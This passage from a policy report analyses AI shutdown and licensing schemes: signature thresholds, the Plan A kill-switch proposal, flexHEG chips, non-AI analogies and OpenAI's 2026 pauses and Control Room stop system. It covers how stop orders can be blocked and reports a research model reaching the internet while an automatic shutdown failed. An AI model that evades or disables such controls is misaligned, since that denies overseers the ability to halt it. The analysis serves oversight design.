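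Allies may also refuse together. If four allies follow one government's lead, that government can halt the model whenever it likes, even though the treaty requires four refusals.

### Protection against a dangerous run

By accepting some accidental halts, the founders gain a better chance of stopping a dangerous run. Suppose a run is dangerous, and each member independently has a 40% chance of recognizing this and refusing to renew. By the same arithmetic, at least 4 members will refuse in 91% of such cases, but at least 8 will refuse in only 21%. A halting threshold of 8 would prevent nearly all accidental halts but let most of these dangerous runs continue.

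The members' judgments are probably not independent here either, because governments that read the same test results will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case where all 15 always reach the same judgment, the chance of a halt is 40% whatever the threshold. A low threshold is most valuable when members have their own experts and access to different evidence.

### Capturing members' shares

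An attacker might steal shares, bribe the officials who guard them or threaten a government. The attacker would need to capture 12 shares to run the model against the members' wishes, but only 4 to stop it. Raising the halting threshold to 8 would double the number of shares needed for sabotage, but 8 captured shares would then be enough to run the model.

Attackers may also already have members on their side. Suppose 10 members want to continue and 5 refuse, one more than is needed to halt. If the supporters have secretly copied 2 of the objectors' shares, they hold 12 shares, enough to renew the licence.

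An attacker can halt the model by preventing 4 members from signing, which doesn't require capturing their shares. Cutting their network connections or damaging their servers would be enough. The harm depends on what people use the model for. An experimental model can stand idle for a day without much harm, but if hospitals and power companies rely on the model, an attacker could halt it to disrupt their services.

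### When everyone must approve

Belfield's proposal for multiparty control requires every party to approve the start of a large training run, so it sets the lowest possible halting threshold. If 15 parties each miss 5% of requests, 54% of requests would fail the first time.

Requiring unanimity is much less disruptive for starting a run than for continuing one, because a missing signature only delays the start. If the parties tried again every day, they would need about two attempts on average. Applying the same rule to daily licences would interrupt a running model 196 times a year.

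MacAskill's two-thirds rule for nine founding countries is less demanding, since blocking decryption would take 4 refusals.

Requiring a majority of governments to approve each licence reduces any single government's power to switch chips off, but requiring all of them to approve does not. Ansari, in the review of hardware methods described earlier, suggests that both rules would reduce it. If 8 of 15 governments must sign each licence, no government can stop the chips alone, but if all 15 must sign, any one of them can. Compared with a licence that only the United States signs, unanimity increases the number of governments that can stop the chips alone from one to 15. It reduces each government's power to keep the chips running, because none can do so without the others.

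If a treaty instead required consensus to disable the chips, they would run until all 15 governments had signed a stop order, so any one government could keep them running by declining to sign. The equivalent licence scheme has an approval threshold of 1 and a halting threshold of 15. Diplomats could describe either treaty as control by consensus, so the treaty's text has to specify whether running or stopping requires everyone's agreement.

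### Two powers with a veto each

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments. Under the plan, the United States and China would slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains how the United States and China would enforce a plan he co-wrote. New American chips would stop unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes this as the eventual goal and says the countries could use cruder kill switches until the technology was ready.

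As a licence scheme, this is a 2-of-2 rule. An American data centre needs China's codes and its own operators' cooperation, so either country can halt it. But the two countries' codes are separate, so if China withheld its codes, American chips would stop while Chinese chips kept working until the United States retaliated.

Kokotajlo expects retaliation and considers it useful. If stopping a rival's new data centres meant losing its own, a country would do it only to prevent something worse, and could not credibly threaten to do it over a tariff. The plan calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

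They also propose a physical version, in which the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each could then seize or destroy the other's machines without attacking its rival's homeland. Kokotajlo hopes this would make a wider war less likely.

Host countries could also halt the data centres on their territory by force. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Mongolia could destroy the American data centres it hosted, and thinks negotiations could fail over who should have such power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes countries other than the United States and China as observers with almost no vote, who would receive data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. A host might therefore be able to shut down chips that it had no formal say in using.

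A third major power makes the arrangement harder to balance. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a case in which Europe catches up and puts some data centres within the United States' reach and others within China's. Neither the United States nor China could then stop all of Europe's chips alone, and China and Europe could jointly start a project that the United States could not halt.

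The negotiators could restore the American veto by requiring codes from both the United States and China for every European chip. But this would give China the same veto, and Europe could already stop its own chips, so any of the three could halt them. If each missed 5% of renewals, 14.3% would fail, compared with 9.75% if only two had to sign.

### Disputes too small for a shutdown

Plan A leaves lesser disagreements to diplomacy. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that could let AI models keep learning while in use. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

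The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement. Countries sign treaties partly so that a fixed procedure, rather than the balance of power, will settle their disputes. The critic doubts that the omission is accidental, since a procedure acceptable to one power would tend to be unacceptable to the other. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even without such a procedure.

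The critic is mathematically right that two parties have few rules to choose from. Either party can cause a deadlock if both must approve, and neither can stop the other if one approval is enough. The only rules that avoid both problems give the whole decision to one party. Adding a third voter would allow a 2-of-3 rule, which always produces a decision but lets the third voter and one power outvote the other power. The critic doubts that either power would accept this.

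### Whether a state would use its veto

Forethought's main worry is that neither country would dare to stop the other. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it would discourage China from enforcing the agreement if the United States broke it. China would have to choose between losing its data centres along with America's and joining a race in which both countries kept theirs.

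Enforcement might even leave China further behind. The plan lets each country store some computing power out of the others' reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. Forethought calculates that in 2040 a mutual shutdown would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. Every refusal counts equally toward the threshold, but refusing can harm one member much more than another.

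Hesitation would also become more dangerous as the agreement aged. Plan A limits software improvements but lets the number of chips grow, so a country that broke the agreement later would have far more computing power. Using the plan's estimates, Forethought calculates that by 2033 AI could improve itself about 25 times as fast as it could have without the build-up. A process that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks, so a government that deliberated for several days might act too late.

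Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a person. Default-off chips are a less drastic way to overcome hesitation. If the Chinese government had to approve every code and each code lasted only a day, American chips would stop while it was still deliberating. But they would also stop whenever officials were merely slow. If China's servers sent the codes automatically, accidental halts would be rare, but American chips would keep running until China decided to stop them.

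Other critics fear that governments would use the veto too readily. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China relies less on AI chips than the United States does and shuts down both countries' chips to gain an advantage. It adds that experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres would be economic hostages. A government that expected to lose its own data centres might strike first, perhaps because of a false alarm.

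These fears are compatible with Forethought's, because the cost of a shutdown differs between countries and changes over time. A government whose economy depended heavily on AI might tolerate a serious violation, while one with less to lose might threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute. Mutual destruction deters both misuse and enforcement, and negotiators cannot change how strongly it deters one without affecting how strongly it deters the other.

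Kokotajlo accepts part of this criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that he worries most about regulators wrongly approving something dangerous, and that he would be happy with a variant that banned new data centres and let software improve instead. But he argues that if other countries decline to shut down a risky project, they presumably consider the danger modest, and the world will still have gained several years to prepare. Yet a country may also hold back because the shutdown would do it too much harm, even if it thinks the danger is great.

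The loss of sovereignty is a separate objection. Friedman thinks China might prefer less capable AI that it controls to more capable AI under an international regime, and objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with interests. Astral Codex Ten defends the chip controls by comparing them to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison is a reasonable answer to people who fear surveillance of ordinary computer users, but it is less reassuring about sovereignty because the drug rules do not let a foreign rival close the factories.

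### Separate thresholds for changing rules and for continuing

An agreement can give each member a veto over new rules without letting each member stop the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how the sealed flexHEG chips could do this.

A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would control the software that contains the rules, and all of them would have to sign any change. Each version would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chips would lock down unless their owners installed a new one. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current version.

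With five approvers, the thresholds are as follows.

| Step | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it | Effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | 5 | 1 | The current rules remain until they expire |
| Extend the current rules | 3 | 3 | The chips lock down at expiry unless all five adopt new rules |

The chips can keep running if all five approvers sign new rules or if any three sign an extension. The first option doesn't make a halt harder, because five willing approvers always include three who could sign an extension. A halt therefore requires three refusals, so a single approver can block new rules but cannot stop the chips. With three-month versions, a halt could take up to three months.

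If four approvers discover a new danger and want stricter rules, the fifth can block the change and keep the existing rules in place. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant approver would largely determine how much risk the whole system accepted. The other four could still refuse an extension, which would force the fifth to choose between stricter rules and a complete lockdown.

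Aarne and Petrie include extensions because, if every renewal needed all five signatures, any approver could demand concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips lock down. An approver that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips would have an especially strong incentive to do this, because only its rivals' chips would lock down.

Some people might want a group of approvers to have this power. Aarne and Petrie note that it could help them demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety. A state without advanced chips of its own has little else to bargain with. But approvers can withhold approval to demand money as well as to demand safety tests.

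Requiring too few signatures to extend the old rules allows a different kind of abuse. Suppose all five approvers adopt stricter rules, but a few of them secretly sign an extension of the previous version and use it in their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist.

If an extension takes m of the five signatures, m approvers can secretly prolong the old rules, and 6 − m can block an extension to extract concessions. Under majority rule, both numbers are 3. If one signature were enough, a single approver could secretly prolong the old rules, but blocking an extension would take all five. With three approvers and a majority of 2, any two could do either against the third's wishes.

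Aarne and Petrie also suggest remedies that do not change the thresholds. Chips could prove remotely which version of the rules they were running, although a country might claim to have lost some chips in transit and move them to a secret data centre. The approvers could also keep their signing keys inside flexHEG processors that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions, but the details still need research.

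### Votes instead of individual vetoes

New rules could instead require k of n votes, with some states holding more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie warn that a winning coalition might then write rules against one country, for example by slowing a type of chip used mainly by that country. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules alone. That takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k they give. If a rule needs 12 of 15 votes, a state with 3 cannot block it, because the others have exactly 12.

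Each state that wants a veto therefore needs 4 of the 15 votes. At most three states can have a veto, which leaves 3 votes for everyone else. To give five states a veto, the agreement would have to raise the requirement to at least 13 votes. At 13, any 3 votes could block, so the five states would need 3 each and would hold all 15.

Smaller states might get more influence by acting together as one approver, as Aarne and Petrie propose. Suppose ten of them decide by majority whether to give their joint signature. Six must agree, so any five can withhold the signature. If every approver must sign, those five small states could block new rules for the whole world.

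Aarne and Petrie point out that some governments might give up a veto and accept majority rule as protection against one country becoming too powerful, if they were unsure which country that would be.

### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet would allow rules to become more permissive but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie note that making updates optional has this effect, because owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. Any approver can block a looser rule before chips receive it, but refusals cannot reverse it afterward.

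This protects owners against a later government that wants to impose abusive restrictions. It could also suit an agreement reached after a serious AI accident. The first rules might forbid nearly all computations above a certain size, and the approvers could then permit particular kinds as they became confident that those were safe. But they could not withdraw permission for a computation that later proved dangerous, or force owners to repair security flaws.

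### Keeping some chips running during a veto

Aarne and Petrie also set out a case for accepting vetoes. Advanced AI could endanger everyone, so perhaps research on it should continue only while every major party consents. The objection is that one refusal could also stop the AI that hospitals and companies use every day.

They suggest requiring regular approval from everyone for research chips, while letting chips that serve users fall back on the baseline ruleset, the list of activities that flexHEG chips permit even without a current licence. This ruleset would allow ordinary use and forbid research on new models. A veto would then be less destructive, and the approvers might not need extensions at all.

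Aarne and Petrie expect that a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips. They also doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely, even if their other chips kept working.

The founders of the 15-member laboratory could use a similar division. They might require 12 signatures to train new models and 8 to keep running models that had already passed their tests. Any 4 members could then stop training. With daily renewal and a 5% absence rate, absences would stop training by accident about twice a year, without interrupting anyone who used the existing models. But if 4 members believed that a model already in use was dangerous, they would need 4 more to halt it.

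## Systems outside AI where continuing needs consent or objectors can stop

Several systems outside AI depend on permissions that someone has to renew, or let objectors stop something under a fixed rule. Problems in these systems have included lost messages, a broken safe, a pandemic and governments that disagreed about what the rules were.

### Web certificates

A secure website presents browsers with a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to its public key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate, which works like a renewable licence because browsers accept it only until it expires. Anyone who steals the matching secret key can impersonate the site. The authority can then revoke the certificate, but this stop order protects visitors only if their browsers receive it.

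Browsers can download lists of revoked certificates or use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority about a single certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, described the weaknesses of such services in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). A page that draws on many domains may need dozens of queries, and if replies are slow, the browser either keeps the visitor waiting or abandons the check. It usually loads the page after abandoning the check, so an attacker can prevent a revocation from taking effect by blocking the reply.

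Authorities may also fail to revoke a certificate when they should. The Forum's rules require them to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, but the Forum acknowledged that this does not happen consistently, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. It called expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison. A browser can check a date against its own clock without contacting anyone.

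Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt closed it mainly to protect privacy, because each query revealed to the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Running the service also took considerable resources. The closure is only weak evidence that stop orders fail, because it had these other causes and Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates.

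In January 2026 Let's Encrypt also made certificates that last only 160 hours, a little over six days, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation is so unreliable that many users remain exposed until a stolen certificate expires, which can take 90 days. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the six-day certificates the default, because many customers have not automated their renewals. It will cut the default lifetime from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

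The whole industry is shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum was once 60 months, and a schedule in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* will reduce it to 47 days. The last column of the table shows how long a thief could use a stolen key on average if no revocation arrived and the theft was equally likely at any point in the certificate's life.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure |
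|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

With a 160-hour certificate, the average exposure would be 80 hours.

The Forum is also limiting how old the evidence behind a renewal may be. An authority can issue a new certificate without checking again that the applicant controls the website, provided its last check is recent enough. The limit was 398 days until March 2026 and will be 10 days from March 2029. If members' servers signed licences automatically, the founders of the 15-member laboratory could similarly have each server stop signing whenever the model's latest safety test was more than ten days old. Renewal would still be automatic, but it would no longer continue indefinitely because of one old decision.

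Twenty-five certificate issuers and all four participating browser makers voted for the schedule, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against it. One of the five, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, called the reduction from 100 days to 47 "too drastic", according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. TWCA feared that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption. Browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a subtle one for an unencrypted site, so a site whose certificate has expired can look worse than one that never had encryption. Licensed AI chips that stopped every time a signature was late could similarly give operators a reason to buy chips that needed no signature.

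Certificates are good evidence that expiry works on a very large scale, but two differences limit how far this evidence applies to AI. The first is that most browsers belong to the people whom expiry protects. A website visitor gains nothing by setting back their computer's clock to accept an impostor's certificate, but the operator of a disputed AI model might gain a great deal by tampering with the chips.

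Refusing to renew a certificate rarely stops a website, because the site needs a certificate from only one authority that browsers trust. The approval threshold is therefore 1. If there were 30 such authorities, all 30 would have to refuse. Shorter certificate lifetimes make a refusal take effect sooner but do not reduce the number of refusals needed.

### The internet's root signing key

Computers find websites through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain back to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate. It normally holds a ceremony four times a year at which staff and outside representatives use the key to sign material for the next three months.

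IANA, the part of ICANN's operation that runs the root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the key (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The officers come from separate organisations unconnected with ICANN. With n = 7 and t = 3, the halting threshold is 7 − 3 + 1 = 5. ICANN has two complete facilities, in California and Virginia, each with its own seven officers. Three officers at either site can activate the key, so blocking it takes five refusals at each.

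A tamper-resistant device holds the whole root key and activates it after receiving three officers' smart cards. The officers hold no shares of the key. The cards' PIN adds little security, because the published policy sets it to 11223344 on every card. Secret sharing applies to a separate key that protects the backup copies. Seven people each hold a share of that key, and restoring it takes five shares. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. The 15-member laboratory would benefit from a similar check, because members might otherwise not notice lost shares until the key stopped working.

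Officers who refused to attend a ceremony would not stop anything immediately. No signature may last longer than 21 days, but each ceremony produces a series of signatures to be used in turn, the last of which can expire up to 180 days later. The short lifetime limits the damage if someone misuses one signature, but it does little to help objectors because the operator already has the next ones.

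A faulty safe, not absent officers, caused the first delay to one of the key's ceremonies. On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in California found they could not open one of the safes. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, noted that no ceremony had needed rescheduling in the previous ten years. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. Once the safe was open, Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the ceremony would start that night, just over three days late.

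The delay did not interrupt the service. IANA noted in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that staff could have moved the ceremony to the Virginia site if necessary. The laboratory could likewise keep a second set of signing equipment elsewhere, so that a single broken lock or server would not delay signing until the current licence expired.

The next ceremony was much harder to hold because the COVID-19 pandemic kept officers in many countries at home at the same time. Three weeks before the forty-first ceremony, Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, wrote that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching the normal quorum. ICANN had spread the officers around the world to make collusion harder, which also made them harder to bring together. If each of seven officers were independently unavailable 5% of the time, fewer than three would be available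 only about once in 166,000 ceremonies, by the same arithmetic as for the laboratory.

ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, to be tried in order:

1. Hold the ceremony in Virginia as planned.
2. Use only people based in the United States. Exactly three of the Virginia site's seven officers lived there, and only two of them could attend on the planned date.
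3. Hold it in California with a minimum of staff and no officers in the room.
4. Stop signing, and ask network operators around the world to turn off their signature checks.

ICANN expected the fourth option to carry a high risk of widespread outages. If ICANN held no ceremony and operators left their checks on, the checks would start failing in July 2020.

ICANN chose the third option. On 23 April seven people met in the Californian facility while the officers took part remotely. Four officers had sent their safe deposit box keys to staff members, who acted for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that the ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so another was not needed that year.

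These measures prevented a lapse, but they also weakened the officers' power to cause one. Once staff had the officers' keys, ICANN had everything it needed to use the root key. Because ICANN also had the nine months of signatures, even a unanimous boycott would have had no effect until early 2021. The officers cooperated throughout, so the episode did not show what would happen if they deliberately refused. But ICANN had designed its facilities to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster, and the current policy still requires an emergency procedure for when too few officers are available.

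The smart cards stay inside ICANN's facilities, and a locksmith got past the lock on the faulty safe in two days. Five refusals at each site are therefore enough only while ICANN chooses to respect them. A country that hosted the laboratory's data centre would have a similar advantage over members abroad. If hospitals relied on the model, the founders would probably also want an emergency procedure, which the host could use to override objections as well as to deal with absences.

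ICANN has also shown that a system can replace the key that everything else depends on. It switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026, after publishing the key in advance so that computers could add it to the keys they accept. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the registry for Japan's internet names, the change went as planned, although ICANN was investigating reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. Petrie's security blocks could not recover from a lost key this way because their public key is permanent.

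### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. People who have the weapon but not the code cannot arm it. Using the weapon therefore requires approval, much as loading a model's weights requires approval when they are encrypted. Whoever controls the code can prevent a launch by withholding it, but withholding it after launch will not stop the missile.

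Calling off a launch that some crews had already ordered would take a separate stop command. That command would have to reach the launch equipment in time. It could have its own threshold, so that one crew might cancel an order that took two crews to give. For an AI laboratory, the coded lock is more like publishing a model than running one, because people can still refuse approval after a model starts running if its chips keep requiring it.

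### Votes that reverse the default

In 2015 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which lifted UN sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear agreement. Under a mechanism diplomats call snapback, if a party to the agreement complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief.

The Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. One permanent member could therefore end the relief by vetoing its continuation. Any seven members could also end it by not voting to continue it, because that would leave at most eight votes in favour.

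If the Council had needed a vote to bring the sanctions back, the same veto would have protected Iran. By changing what happened without a vote, the drafters gave the power to restore sanctions to the coalitions that could block a resolution instead of those that could pass one. This is almost the dual access structure, except that a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution, whereas a key holder who does nothing counts as refusing. The Council can distinguish abstaining from refusing because it counts votes, as the combiner described earlier would.

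Britain, France and Germany started the snapback in August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China reject this outcome. At a Council meeting a year later, the Russian delegation argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council no longer had any basis to consider the matter, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. If the snapback was valid, however, the older sanctions had returned before that date.

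News reports reflect the same dispute. Associated Press (2026) describes the sanctions as "reimposed", while the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV treats the resolution as expired in *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran after Resolution 2231 expiry* (2026). The lapse changed the legal position only for governments that accepted it, whereas a browser can reject an expired certificate without any agreement among governments. If the laboratory's treaty ended permission to run the model after a complaint, but the chips did not enforce this, the host country could dispute the complaint and keep running the model.

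The dispute soon spread to the monitoring of the sanctions. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that a day later other Council members were pressing to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions. The United States also proposed extending the mandate of the committee's panel of experts, which was due to end on 26 September. Anadolu Agency reports that 11 members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension.

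In 2025 any permanent member could have used its veto to restore the sanctions. But the experts' mandate to monitor those sanctions also needed renewal, and in 2026 two permanent members used their vetoes to end it. The renewal would also have failed under the laboratory's 12-of-15 rule, because four members did not support it.

The snapback suggests another rule for the laboratory. Licences could normally last a year, but a complaint from any member could shorten the current licence to 30 days, after which continuing would require 12 signatures. Absences could then halt the model only at the annual renewal or after a complaint, instead of every day. But the complaint has to reach the chips, so an operator might block it, just as it could block a stop order.

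The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, makes adoption the default. When an expert panel rules on a trade dispute and neither side appeals, the members adopt its report unless they all agree to reject it. Under ordinary consensus, the losing country could block the report by itself and would have good reason to. The WTO's rule instead lets any one country ensure adoption by refusing to reject the report, and the winner will normally want to.

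This shows how a rule can protect a decision from the party it goes against. The laboratory could treat safety inspectors' findings the same way, stopping the model unless all 15 members voted to overrule the inspectors. But if the rule were applied to stop orders, it would do the opposite of what the founders want, like the treaty that required consensus to disable the chips.

### Where a lapse helps and where it harms

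The table compares what happens in each system if nobody acts, and who can prevent the system or decision from continuing.

| System | If nobody acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | It expires | The issuing authority by revoking it, or every authority by refusing to renew |
| Root key signatures | They expire | Five officers at each of two sites |
| Nuclear weapon with a coded lock | It stays locked | Whoever can withhold the code |
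| Sanctions relief for Iran, after a complaint | It ends after 30 days | One permanent member, or any seven members |
| UN experts monitoring the sanctions | Their mandate ends | One permanent member, or any seven members |
| WTO panel report, if nobody appeals | Members adopt it | All members together |

Certificates lapse unless renewed and can also be revoked by a stop command, but their issuers increasingly rely on the lapse. Root signatures, sanctions relief and the experts' mandate also lapse unless renewed, although the countdown for sanctions relief begins only after a complaint. The WTO's rejection vote is a stop command with the highest possible threshold. A coded lock has neither mechanism, since it only prevents a weapon from being armed.

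ICANN's signatures have come closest to a disastrous accidental lapse, which ICANN avoided by relaxing its own rules. Expired certificates do smaller but more frequent harm, interrupting websites whose owners forgot to renew them. The veto that ended the experts' mandate was deliberate, but the 11 members that wanted the sanctions monitored still considered it harmful because it removed the monitors and left the sanctions in dispute.

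The founders should therefore not apply one renewal rule to everything in the laboratory. If the inspectors' mandate expired unless 12 members renewed it, any 4 members could end the inspections by withholding their votes, including 4 that wanted to hide a dangerous run. Permission to run the model can lapse by default, but inspections should continue until a large majority votes to end them.

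## Stop orders for AI in laboratories and law

In most of the halts of AI systems that companies and governments carried out or proposed in 2026, someone gave an order, and whoever controlled the machines was supposed to obey it. None of the prominent cases depended on key holders withholding their shares.

### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped parts of its research several times that year. The first halt followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.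 In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

In the same document, OpenAI says its monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. It expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A halt is therefore the default when they are unsure, much as inaction in the Security Council ended the sanctions relief for Iran. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the three teams disagree. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

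OpenAI began another pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

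In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that a job's model output will end within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works:

1. Monitoring software examines the model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
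2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it does not.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. A stored permission is in effect a renewable licence that lasts less than a minute. The order to stop is a command, but it works by denying the job its next permission.

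This also makes the jobs default-off. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone disables or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until the system recovers. OpenAI applies this to all research on its most advanced models. A breakdown would interrupt researchers but not customers, because the public services run on a separate system with its own emergency procedures.

OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a job starts only when a person or the monitoring software triggers the stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the job would run for just over an hour before stopping. Automatic halts avoid the wait for staff review. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that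 training now takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

Control Room is good evidence that a halt can be fast when one organisation owns the machines, writes the software and employs the people who give the orders. It gives outsiders no power to stop anything, and OpenAI can change the permission check or lift a pause at any time.

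In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Approval would then depend on a positive argument for safety, not just the absence of an alarm. But unless outsiders assess the documents, the company that wants to continue the run will also decide whether they are good enough.

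*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting technical staff and leaders each trigger an emergency pause, while a board of experts with legal authority from Congress approves or rejects the training of new models. As with other stop orders, letting either group order a pause does not make approval harder to obtain. The founders of the 15-member laboratory could similarly let its engineers stop a run without giving them a share of the approval key.

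### An export-control order with a global effect

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein in *Lawfare*, Anthropic could not verify the nationality of so many users, so it had to withdraw the models worldwide to comply. They returned on 1 July.

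The department had legal authority over a company that ran its models on servers it could control. The company obeyed, so the department did not need a share of any key or a special chip. Users and governments elsewhere also lost access, but they had no say.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so if everyone working at a laboratory were a permitted user, the laboratory could comply with such an order and keep running its model internally. The June order is therefore stronger evidence that a government can withdraw a commercial service than that it can halt the development of a model.

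Rozenshtein argues that the episode showed that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, calls export control a blunt instrument that officials had to improvise with. He objects that they had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

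On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to create such a procedure, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). As introduced, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that kept its model to itself would fall outside this definition, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could revise it annually.

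Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular users or shut the whole system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there was a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, reducing its computing power and moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. The last measure would answer Lieu's complaint about the June order, since hospitals could keep an older model while the company suspended the new one.

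The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
2. The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
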